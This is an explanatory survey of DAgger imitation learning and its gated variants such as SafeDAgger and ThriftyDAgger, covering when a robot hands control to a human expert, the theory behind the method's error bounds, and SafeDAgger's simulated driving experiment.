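# DAgger and the gates that decide when a robot hands control to a human: SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and their successors

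## What is DAgger, and what does a gate add to it?

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a method for teaching a robot a task by example. The robot acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the robot reached, and a learning algorithm retrains the robot on all the answers collected so far. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced the method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and tested it mainly on video games. It is awkward to use on a physical robot, because the robot is in control for much of the training while only half-trained. Later versions therefore add a gate, a rule that decides at each moment whether the robot or the expert is in control. Some gates mainly protect the robot and whatever is near it, while others mainly save the expert's time.

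### Why demonstrations alone fall short

DAgger is a method for imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples of someone performing it. As Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, this approach is useful because a teacher can often demonstrate a behaviour more easily than an engineer can program it.

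The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. An expert, either a person or a program that already does the task well, operates the robot while a computer records pairs: what the sensors observed and what the expert did. Supervised learning then fits a policy, meaning a function from observations to actions, to those pairs. For a driving task, Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, look for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

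$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert \pi(o_n)-\pi_{\text{exp}}(o_n)\rVert^2,$$

where $o_1,\dots,o_N$ are the recorded observations and $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's policy. Other measures of error would do as well. The robot never has to act on its own until training is over.

Fitting demonstrated actions can work surprisingly well. In 1988, Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a driving system that used a neural network with one hidden layer of five units. Osa and colleagues count its autonomous drive across North America among the field's first successes. The method is still a standard way to train robots, large models included, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

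Small errors can compound when a policy learns only from an expert's demonstrations. Suppose a gripper closes slightly off-centre on a cup. The expert always grasped the cup squarely, so no training pair shows what to do with one that hangs at an angle. The policy's next action is therefore likely to be worse than the last, and it leads to a state even less like those in the training data. In most uses of supervised learning, a wrong prediction has no effect on the next input, but a robot's mistakes affect its next inputs. The resulting mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches is called covariate shift. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task.

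Zhang and Cho describe the problem in terms of the states each policy can reach. A good driver reaches few states, because a good driver avoids the situations that come before a crash. Recordings of a more careful demonstrator therefore contain less about how to recover from dangerous situations, so low error on recorded data is weak evidence that a robot will complete its task. *Physical AI* cites a comparison of six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks, in which low error on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee success at the task.

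### The DAgger loop

To remedy this, DAgger collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner reaches. The learner, or novice, is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\text{nov},i}$ is the novice at iteration $i$. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first novice on the recordings. So far this is behavioural cloning.
2. Run a mixture of the two policies. At each time step, execute the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the novice's action with probability $1-\beta_i$.
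3. Label every state visited during the run with the action the expert would take there, whichever policy was in control.
4. Add these labelled states, $\mathcal{D}_i$, to everything collected before: $\mathcal{D} \leftarrow \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_i$.
5. Train the next novice, $\pi_{\text{nov},i+1}$, on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of iterations, then return whichever novice does best on validation.

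Step 3 is the most important because it records what the robot should have done in states that demonstrations miss, such as when a cup is at an angle or a car is halfway off the road. When the novice is in control, the robot records the expert's action as a label but doesn't execute it. Step 4 gives the method its name. Because the old labels stay in the data, each new novice must learn to handle the situations that all its predecessors reached, as well as those in the latest batch.

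The mixing probability $\beta$ is optional. Ross and colleagues usually set it to 1 in the first iteration, so that the expert provides the starting data, and their analysis then requires only that its average over the iterations approach zero. It can shrink by a constant factor each iteration, or drop to zero after the first and leave the novice in sole control from then on. They report that dropping it to zero immediately often performs best. They kept the expert involved to improve the data, not to prevent damage. Early novices make mistakes that lead to many states a better novice will never reach, and labels for those states are largely wasted.

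### The 2011 experiments

The first test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The kart moved at a fixed speed around a track that floats in space, so a steering error could send it over the edge. The policy, a simple linear function of the pixels in a 25-by-19 version of the game image, updated the steering five times a second. A human expert supplied the correct steering. Training ran for 20 iterations, each adding one lap, or about 1,000 data points. After the first iteration, the novice drove alone.

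Behavioural cloning got no better as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover from the kart's own mistakes. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five iterations, and never did after fifteen. An earlier method called SMILe, which ends with a random mixture of policies, still fell off about twice a lap after twenty iterations.

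For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and the novice chose which of four buttons to press from features of the image. The score was the average distance Mario travelled on randomly generated stages, which averaged between 4,200 and 4,300 units long. The cloned policy scored badly because of covariate shift. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the training data never showed Mario standing right up against one, and the cloned Mario would walk into an obstacle and stay there. With DAgger, the novice also got stuck in early iterations, but the expert labelled those states and later novices learned to jump free.

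In the same game, halving $\beta$ at each iteration led to an average distance of 3,030, against 2,980 when it dropped to zero at once. Ross and colleagues suggest that under the abrupt schedule the early data filled up with near-copies of Mario stuck in the same place, whereas under the gradual one an occasional expert action freed him to move on and make other mistakes. Reducing $\beta$ much more slowly, as $0.9^{i-1}$ at iteration $i$, slowed learning considerably. The difference between the two better schedules is slight and the explanation is tentative, but the result does suggest that a well-timed rescue can improve the data as well as save the run.

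Errors had no lasting consequences in either game. When the kart fell off the track, the simulator put it back in the middle, so the experiments did not measure the harm that could come from letting a bad novice drive.

### What the coin toss ignores

Outside a simulator, two features of the loop become defects.

One problem is how DAgger chooses who acts. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, describe the rule as a weighted coin toss. The outcome doesn't depend on what is happening to the robot. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the novice's action is executed with probability 0.7, whether the novice is about to steer into a wall or is on an empty road. *DropoutDAgger* (2017) and its successor, *EnsembleDAgger*, by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), start from this observation. The abrupt schedule that did well in the games is the worst case for a robot, because it gives full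 control to a novice trained on only the first round of demonstrations.

Raising $\beta$ makes training safer, but it also reduces the data DAgger depends on, which comes from states the robot's own policy reaches. At $\beta=1$ the expert is always in control, the robot visits only the expert's states, and the method becomes behavioural cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can pick a good value in advance for an arbitrary task, or that a satisfactory value always exists. That seems right to me, because a single probability has to cover both an empty road, where $\beta$ should be low, and the approach to a wall, where it should be high.

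DAgger's other defect is the number of labels it needs. Zhang and Cho measure a method's efficiency by how often it queries the expert, and DAgger does so for every state it collects. Twenty laps of Super Tux Kart require about 20,000 labels. At five labels a second, a person would have to steer for more than an hour without a break to train a linear policy on one track. Super Mario Bros. needed 5,000 labels per iteration, or 100,000 over the full run, but the expert there was a planning program, which could easily supply them.

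People also tend to give worse labels under these conditions. A person turning a wheel that is not connected to the car gets no feedback from it, and people do not drive well without that feedback. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) add in *LazyDAgger* that a learner may reach states so unlike those a human would visit that the human can hardly judge how to act correctly there.

The two defects can occur separately. A physical robot whose expert is a program has a safety problem but plenty of labels, while a simulated robot taught by a person has few labels but no safety problem. This helps explain why the methods aim to fix different problems. Menda and colleagues, for instance, say they were not concerned with reducing the number of queries during an episode.

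### What a gate is

A gate replaces the coin toss with a rule that depends on the situation. Menda and colleagues make the substitution explicit by writing DAgger as a fixed loop with one interchangeable part, a decision rule that picks the acting policy at each time step. In notation close to that of Kelly and colleagues, the combined system follows

$$\pi_i(x_t)=g(x_t)\,\pi_{\text{exp}}(x_t)+\bigl(1-g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{nov},i}(o_t),$$

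where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $o_t$ is the part of it that the novice observes. The gate $g$ equals 1 when the expert acts and 0 when the novice does. Original DAgger fits the same formula if $g$ is a random draw that comes out as 1 with probability $\beta_i$, whatever the state. The states in which a gate lets the novice act form its permitted set. An unbroken stretch of expert control is an intervention, and each change from robot to human control is a context switch.

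In a human-gated method, such as HG-DAgger ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), the expert evaluates $g$. The expert watches the robot, takes over when it enters a region that looks unsafe, brings it back and then releases control. This requires no mathematical definition of danger, but the expert must watch constantly. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that such monitoring is a heavy burden and becomes impractical when a few people supervise many robots.

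In a robot-gated method, the robot's software computes a quantity at each time step and calls the expert when that quantity crosses a threshold. Between calls, the expert can do other work or supervise other robots. Because the quantity replaces a person's judgment by eye, the method is only as safe as the link between that quantity and real danger. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) point out in *Reward-DAgger* that most existing robot gates depend on the particular policy or task, so each round of retraining can throw off the threshold's calibration.

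Researchers still use human gating, even as robots have improved. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a form of it on a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They combined the human corrections with reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. *SOP* (2026) runs HG-DAgger continuously on a fleet of robots, streaming interventions into a shared data store while a central learner keeps updating the model.

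### What the later methods change

The gated methods keep DAgger's basic loop. They start from demonstrations, run the combined system of learner and expert, add the new labels to the old ones, and train again. They change who acts, and most also change which states get a label.

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger uses its gate to decide both who acts and which states the expert labels. A second learned policy predicts whether the novice is about to differ too much from the expert. When it predicts a large difference, the expert drives and labels only those states. HG-DAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger also record the expert's actions only during interventions. EnsembleDAgger's gate decides only who acts. The expert still labels every state visited, so a human expert would have nearly as much to do as under the original DAgger.

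*PredActor* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, separates the choices more finely, into who visits the state, who supplies the label and whether the sample joins the training data. The distinction is useful, but the same passage incorrectly describes HG-DAgger as using a learned uncertainty threshold to gate interventions. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to intervene during training. The method does learn an uncertainty threshold from the moments when the human took over, but Kelly and colleagues used it to assess the finished policy.

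Collecting labels only when the expert intervenes saves a great deal of work, but it leaves the data without corrections for dangerous states where the gate fails to hand over control. Under original DAgger, a novice may well drive into a wall, but the expert still labels every state on the way there. If a gate doesn't hand over control during the same approach, the robot hits the wall and the data set gains no corrections from it.

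The table lists the main methods and the quantity each gate uses. "Discrepancy" is the distance between the novice's action and the expert's in the same state. "Doubt" is the variance among the actions that an ensemble, several novice networks trained side by side, proposes for one state. ThriftyDAgger's "novelty" is nearly the same measure. Diff-DAgger and Reward-DAgger are more recent. Li and colleagues describe Diff-DAgger as a method for diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point in stages. Their own method, Reward-DAgger, uses a separate model that estimates task progress from camera images.

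| Method | Who switches control | What the gate uses |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Chance | A random draw with probability $\beta$ |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | Predicted discrepancy |
| EnsembleDAgger | Robot | Actual discrepancy and doubt |
| HG-DAgger | Human | The expert's own judgement of danger |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | Predicted discrepancy to call the expert; actual discrepancy, with a stricter threshold, to hand back |
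| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | Novelty or risk (one minus the estimated discounted probability of reaching the goal) to call the expert; actual discrepancy and risk to hand back |
| Diff-DAgger | Robot | The diffusion policy's denoising loss on its proposed action |
| Reward-DAgger | Robot | A sharp drop or a plateau in estimated task progress |

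## What do DAgger's guarantees promise, and do they hold with a gate?

DAgger guarantees that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from its policy's mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the task, whereas a cloned policy's worst-case loss grows with the square of the length. The proof requires the expert to give up control as training goes on. A gate that keeps calling the expert breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer covers the novice acting alone, though a version of it still covers the novice and the expert as a team.

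### How mistakes add up

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits, how much can these disagreements add to the total cost?

1. Until the first disagreement, the robot goes exactly where the expert would have gone. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the error rate at step $t$ of the expert's runs.
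2. After that, the robot may be in states that the demonstrations never covered, and nothing limits its error rate there. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most $T$.
3. The total is at most $\sum_t \epsilon_t T$. Since the $\epsilon_t$ average $\epsilon$, they sum to $T\epsilon$, and the extra cost is at most $T^2\epsilon$.

With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 100, which rules nothing out because the total cost of a 100-step run cannot exceed 100. Real problems can come close to this bound. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. At this error rate, the program would make one mistake in 100 steps if it were always given the correct previous item, but it makes about 29 when it uses its own predictions.

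The linear bound comes from comparing a series of hybrid runs. In hybrid $k$, the novice acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert for the rest, so hybrid 0 is all expert and hybrid $T$ is all novice. Neighbouring hybrids differ only in who acts at a single step. If the novice picks the expert's action there, the cost does not change. If it picks another, the cost rises by at most $u$, the extra cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the $T$ differences gives

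$$J(\pi_{\text{nov}})\le J(\pi_{\text{exp}})+uT\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the novice's error rate in the states that the novice itself reaches. In the same example, the novice makes one mistake per run on average, and the extra cost is at most 1 if $u=1$ and at most 5 if $u=5$.

Later papers call $u$ the recoverability constant and write it as $\mu$. It is small when the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, such as when a car drifts slightly within its lane. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again 100.

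Comparing the two bounds makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because they use $\epsilon$ for different things. For a cloned policy, $\epsilon$ is the error on a fixed set of states, which ordinary supervised learning can make small, while in DAgger's linear bound it is the error on the states the novice itself visits, which change each time the novice is retrained.

### What no-regret learning contributes

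DAgger deals with this moving target by borrowing from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a series of choices and find out the loss from each one only afterwards. Each DAgger iteration is one round. The algorithm picks a novice, the robot runs, and the loss $\ell_i$ is the average error in the states visited on that run. Regret is the gap between the algorithm's average loss and that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight:

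$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_{\text{nov},i})-\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)\le\gamma_N.$$

A no-regret algorithm makes $\gamma_N$ shrink to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows. DAgger retrains on all the data so far, which is a standard no-regret rule known as Follow-the-Leader.

Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss of that best policy in hindsight. The novices' average loss is then at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$, so at least one novice's loss is no higher than that. If the novices control the robot, each round measures a novice's loss in states it reached itself. At least one novice therefore has low error in its own states, as the linear bound requires.

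The argument rests on several assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, so that there is one best policy and new data shift it less and less. This is true for the regularised linear controller in the kart experiment, but not for the weights of a neural network. The loss must also be at least 1 wherever the novice and expert choose different actions. The learner must be able to represent a policy that fits the expert's answers across all the collected states, or $\epsilon_N$ will be large. Finally, $u$ must be small, which means the expert must be able to recover from the novice's mistakes.

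The guarantee also requires many iterations, a number that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$ even with unlimited data in each iteration. With a fixed number of runs per iteration, the number of iterations in the basic analysis by Ross and colleagues grows in proportion to $u^2T^2$, although they expect that a finer analysis would lower it. The kart needed only 15 iterations for laps of about 1,000 steps, so DAgger did much better there than the theorem guarantees.

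### What a permanent gate changes

DAgger's mixing probability $\beta$ has to shrink toward zero because the labels come from states visited by a mixture of the expert and the novice, while the guarantee applies to the novice acting alone.

The novice controls all $T$ steps of a run with probability $(1-\beta)^T$, where $\beta$ is the probability that the expert takes any given step. If $\beta$ stayed at 0.05, the novice would control every step in only $0.95^{100}\approx 0.6\%$ of 100-step runs. In the rest, the expert would step in at least once, and the novice might never have reached the later states unaided.

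Ross and colleagues' theorem accounts for this mismatch by adding a penalty to the novice's error. If $\beta$ stays above $1/T$, here 1%, the penalty is twice the largest possible loss, so the bound holds for any policy, however bad, and collecting more data does not reduce the penalty.

Nearly the same reasoning applies to a gate, although it does not act at random. The team and the unaided novice pass through the same states until the gate first calls the expert, so how much their states can differ depends on the share of runs in which the gate calls the expert at least once. That share can be high even if the expert drives very little. The controller in the SafeDAgger experiments acted 30 times a second, so a one-minute drive has 1,800 steps, and one brief intervention is enough to change the rest of the drive.

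The linear bound does survive for the team. It holds for any policy, and a novice and an expert joined by a fixed gate are together a policy. The team makes no mistakes while the expert is acting, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{team}})\le J(\pi_{\text{exp}})+uT\epsilon_{\text{perm}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{perm}}$ is the fraction of all steps at which the novice is in control and disagrees with the expert. Here $u$ only has to cover mistakes made inside the permitted set. A good gate can therefore help twice, by making mistakes rarer and by keeping the novice away from places where they are expensive. But this is a promise about a robot that can still call its expert, and it ends when the expert leaves.

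More training may not improve this bound for methods that collect labels only during interventions, because the bound depends on errors inside the permitted set, where these methods collect no new labels.

Zhang and Cho write that SafeDAgger "inherits much of the theoretical guarantees" of DAgger. They argue that one can gradually raise the threshold $\tau$, the predicted discrepancy at which the robot calls the expert. Once $\tau$ exceeds every discrepancy, the novice always drives, as in DAgger with $\beta=0$.

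This is right about who drives but wrong about what the novice learns. With $\tau$ that high, a correct prediction never triggers a call to the expert, and SafeDAgger collects labels only when it makes a call, so the data set stops growing. DAgger's proof depends on those missing labels. Asking the expert to label a random sample of the states where the novice drove would probably restore much of the guarantee, but it would use up some of the queries saved.

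Zhang and Cho kept $\tau$ at 0.0025 and did not try the rising schedule. They found that the expert's share of the driving still fell as the novice improved, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the share goes to zero.

### Does interaction beat cloning at all?

Comparing $T^2\epsilon$ with $uT\epsilon$ takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given. Someone training a robot instead has some number of demonstrations, $n$, and wants to know how good a policy they will produce. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) compares behavior cloning and DAgger for a given $n$ and finds that much of DAgger's advantage disappears.

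They assume a deterministic expert and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's own, a condition called realizability. Their version of cloning minimises the logarithmic loss, which grows as the policy gives less probability to the action the expert took. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cloned policy falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

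where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. In the same terms, DAgger's bound is proportional to $uT\log|\Pi|/n$. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$, and both bounds grow linearly with the length of the task. DAgger's is clearly better only when $u$ is well below 1.

The improvement comes from counting runs that contain a wrong action instead of counting wrong actions. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 wrong actions, so $\epsilon=0.01$. If there is one in every run, every run may go badly, and the $T^2\epsilon$ bound has to allow for this case. If all 100 are in the same run, the other 99 runs are perfect and the average cost per run is at most 1. Training with the logarithmic loss directly limits the fraction of runs that contain any disagreement between the expert and the clone. That fraction is the same whichever of them is driving, because the two runs coincide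 until the first disagreement.

Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which no method can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times $T/n$. This holds even if $u=1$ and the expert labels every state the learner visits. A gate that reduces the number of labels gives the learner less information, so it cannot reduce the number of runs needed on such a problem.

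In principle, interaction with the expert should never hurt. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that a learner that can query the expert can always just follow the expert's actions, which gives it the same data as demonstrations. Researchers disagree about when interaction helps.

One case is a learner with a separate policy for every time step. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studied interactive learners under the recoverability assumption. Foster and colleagues credit this line of work with showing a gap between $uT$ with interaction and $T^2$ without it, for problems with few enough states to list in a table. Without recoverability, growth can be quadratic in the worst case even if the learner queries the expert. But this exception rarely matters in practice, because robots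 nearly always use one network for all time steps.

Realizability is a more serious concern. Foster and colleagues ensured it in their experiments by giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert, but it isn't guaranteed with a human expert. If even the best candidate policy disagrees with the expert at some small rate, the performance loss of one standard form of cloning again includes that rate multiplied by $RT$.

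The case for interaction is also strongest here. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy but any error is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that only has demonstrations must learn to copy the first action, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction from a handful of episodes.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert in states the learner reaches and learns the expert's value function, which is the total reward expected after each action if the expert acts from then on. OVI works whenever the learner's network can represent that function, even if the network is too small to represent the expert's policy. They prove that learning from demonstrations alone cannot achieve this in general. In simulated control tasks,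 OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

That would matter for a robot whose small onboard network has to imitate a powerful planner. But it is not a way to save labels, because the bound on the number of queries grows with the fifth power of the task's length and the inverse fourth power of the shortfall the user will accept.

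### Counting labels instead of runs

Foster and colleagues count fully labelled runs, but many gates are designed so that the expert labels only part of each run. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead, and interaction then looks considerably better. Their algorithm, STAGGER, lets the novice complete a run, picks one state from it at random, asks the expert to label that state and updates the novice immediately. With $N$ labels, the shortfall is at most about $uT\log|\Pi|/N$.

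Suppose each interactive label takes $C$ times as much expert effort as one step of a demonstration. Putting the same effort into demonstrations gives a bound of about $RT\log|\Pi|/(CN)$, so interactive labels are the better choice when $C$ is well below $R/u$. For a 100-step task with $R=100$ and $u=5$, $R/u=20$, so an interactive label could take several times as much effort as a demonstration step and still be worthwhile.

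Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps each. With half as many labels, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks, with smaller gains on the easier ones.

STAGGER needs a fresh run for every label, and the novice drives throughout with nobody to stop it. Li and Zhang's accounting leaves out both of these, which would be the greatest burdens on a physical robot. Gated methods collect labels in unbroken stretches, and Li and Zhang acknowledge that a short stretch of correction may take less effort than separate queries about the same states, but they leave that case to future work. Their result therefore supports labelling selected states, but does not settle whether interventions are a good way to select them.

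STAGGER chooses its states at random. Asking only when the answer is in doubt might do better, and *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) had already shown that active querying can need significantly fewer labels than passive imitation. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise rule for doing this when the expert's answers are noisy.

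At each state, their algorithm considers all the models of the expert that fit past answers about as well as the current one, and finds the largest difference between any of their predictions and the current prediction. It asks the expert only if the preferred action's lead over the runner-up is small compared with that difference. Otherwise, with high probability, the expert favours the same action. The doubt that EnsembleDAgger measures is a rough substitute for this difference, using a few trained networks in place of every plausible model.

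Their guarantee depends on how clearly the expert prefers one action to the others. If the preference is clear in every state that a noise-free version of the expert would visit, and the set of models is finite, then the total shortfall and the number of queries both stay bounded, up to logarithmic factors, however many runs the robot makes. The assumption is fairly mild because it allows the expert to be unsure in states that only a novice reaches, just as a human driver may not know what to do in an unfamiliar emergency.

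The bound on queries also contains a factor called the eluder dimension, which measures how many times models that fit every earlier answer can still be wrong about the next one. For a finite set of models, it can be almost as large as the number of models. Sekhari and colleagues prove, for the one-step version of the problem, that some such factor is unavoidable in the worst case. Selective querying can therefore avoid many queries on some problems but few on others. On Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task, their algorithm performed as well as learners that query at every step, with far fewer queries.

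They also show that without interaction, a learner may need on the order of $2^T$ noisy demonstrations. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result because the two papers set different goals. In the earlier paper, the learner has to match what the expert would do without the noise, while Foster and colleagues only ask it to do as well as the expert actually does, noise included.

For robot safety, the main limitation is that this rule decides when to ask the expert for a label, not when to hand over control. The novice acts first, and the algorithm then decides whether to ask about the state it was in. The theory gives good reason to use uncertainty to save the expert's time, but it does not show that uncertainty will keep a robot safe.

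### Continuous actions

Most of the bounds above count each action as right or wrong, but a steering angle is never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can fit a smooth function ever more closely and still, in the worst case, have zero probability of matching its exact value. Its error rate is then 1 if each action is counted as right or wrong, which makes both $T^2\epsilon$ and $uT\epsilon$ uninformative as bounds.

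Measuring errors by distance fixes the counting problem, but cloning has a worse one, because its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. Over $T$ steps, a similarly smooth clone can still have an execution error at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 131.

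The construction uses two possible worlds, each with an expert whose policy keeps that world stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are not enough to tell which world the robot is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate neither expert. The result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy that is deterministic or adds the same noise in every state.

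More complicated policies can avoid exponential growth in error. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and committing to several actions at a time did better still. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. But if the system is unstable, no method that relies on demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Such growth is not inevitable in practice. Foster and colleagues found that a clone's performance on Walker2d, a simulated walking task with continuous actions, did not get worse as the task got longer.

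Simchowitz and colleagues did not analyse learners that query the expert, but the hybrid-run argument suggests that querying should help in their stable systems. In this case, $u$ is replaced by $L$, the extra cost per unit of discrepancy when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Since the expert keeps the real system stable, $L$ stays bounded however long the task lasts. If a gate kept the discrepancy below $d$ whenever the novice was in control, the team's extra cost would be at most $LTd$. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for gating on discrepancy, but it assumes that the gate never misjudges the discrepancy.

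### Average cost and the chance of disaster

DAgger's guarantee and the bounds that favour interaction all limit the expected total cost. An expected cost of 1 per run could mean a slight wobble in every run or a wrecked robot once in a hundred runs, and the difference matters for most purposes.

Such a bound applies to crashes if the cost is 1 when a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to it if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Near a wall, $u$ may be 1. In that case, with $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound guarantees only that the novice crashes with probability at most 1. To guarantee an added risk of at most one in a thousand, the novice could disagree with the expert no more than once in 100,000 steps.

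Used this way, the bound of Foster and colleagues also requires many demonstrations. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, it takes about 140,000 to guarantee an added crash risk below one in a thousand. A real robot may well need far fewer, but these theorems cannot establish that. Simchowitz and colleagues bound the probability of large errors directly, proving that in their hard systems it is at least a constant, so these errors are not rare.

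DAgger's training also doesn't distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that methods of this kind neither need nor benefit from information about how bad each action is. A ten-degree deviation from the expert's steering angle counts the same beside a wall as on an empty road. They propose a variant that uses this information, but someone then has to supply it.

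Finally, DAgger's guarantee applies to the best policy found by the end of training. Early novices can still be terrible, and the guarantee places no useful limit on how often they crash. A gate matters most for safety during this early period. Analyzing that period requires a different theory, which deals with asking for help when mistakes are irreversible.

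## Can a robot predict when it will disagree with the expert?

A robot can predict disagreement well enough to be useful, at least in a driving simulator. SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict when the novice's action will differ too much from the expert's, and the expert takes over whenever the network predicts this. LazyDAgger calls the expert in the same way but uses a different rule to give control back, because SafeDAgger tends to switch back and forth. Neither method measures danger, and a small disagreement can ruin the task while a large one can be harmless.

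### SafeDAgger's classifier

SafeDAgger measures discrepancy as a squared distance,

$$\Delta(o)=\lVert \pi_{\text{nov}}(o)-\pi_{\text{exp}}(o)\rVert^2,$$

where $o$ is the novice's observation. The user picks a threshold $\tau$, and a state counts as safe if $\Delta(o)\le\tau$. Computing $\Delta$ requires the expert's action, however, and a robot that asked for it at every step would save no queries. Zhang and Cho therefore train a classifier that looks only at the observation and predicts whether $\Delta$ exceeds $\tau$.

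The SafeDAgger paper suggests that predicting disagreement should be easier than driving. The classifier only has to recognize where the novice is likely to get the steering angle wrong, without knowing the right one, and it might do that simply by telling a crowded road from an empty one.

1. The expert drives, and a computer records two data sets, $\mathcal{D}_0$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$.
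2. Train the first novice on $\mathcal{D}_0$.
3. Compute the novice's discrepancy on every recorded state, mark each state safe or unsafe according to $\tau$, and train the classifier on those marks.
4. Run the car. At each step the novice acts if the classifier's output is "safe", and the expert acts if it is "unsafe".
5. Throw away the states that the classifier marked safe. Keep the others, with the expert's actions as labels.
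6. Add these to the data, retrain the novice, recompute the marks for the new novice, retrain the classifier and return to step 4.

Step 5 reduces the number of queries to the expert. It also concentrates the training data on states that the current novice finds hard, which Zhang and Cho compare to a curriculum that adjusts as the novice improves.

Step 1 uses a second data set because the novice has already fitted $\mathcal{D}_0$, so its errors on those states understate its errors elsewhere. But the expert also drove during the collection of $\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$, so the first classifier learns only from states that an expert reaches. It therefore has the same covariate shift problem as the novice it is supposed to check.

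Step 5 makes the classifier's mistakes harder to correct, because the expert never labels a state that the classifier wrongly marks as safe. The classifier may also share the novice's blind spots, because it takes its input from the novice's last convolutional layer. If that layer doesn't encode an obstacle, neither network can react to it.

### The driving experiment

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. They added lane markings to imitate a motorway and put 40 other cars on each training track. The novice was a convolutional network that used images from a front-facing camera to choose a steering angle and whether to brake. The expert was a program that read the car's position, heading, speed and distance to other cars from the simulator. It kept to its lane, overtaking slower cars if a neighbouring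 lane was free and braking if not.

Steering ranged from −1 to 1, and $\tau$ was 0.0025, so the gate allowed a steering difference of up to 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. Zhang and Cho chose this value so that roughly a fifth of the initial examples would count as unsafe, and 22.30% did.

The discrepancy covered only steering, so a novice that held its lane perfectly but failed to brake for the car ahead would have a discrepancy of zero. In a sample of frames, however, the classifier seemed to mark a state as unsafe when other cars were present or the road entered a sharp curve.

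SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labelled states over three iterations. Ordinary DAgger collected up to 390,000 states per iteration, and Zhang and Cho randomly sampled as many of these as SafeDAgger had added. They then let each policy drive up to three laps of each test track, once with traffic and once without.

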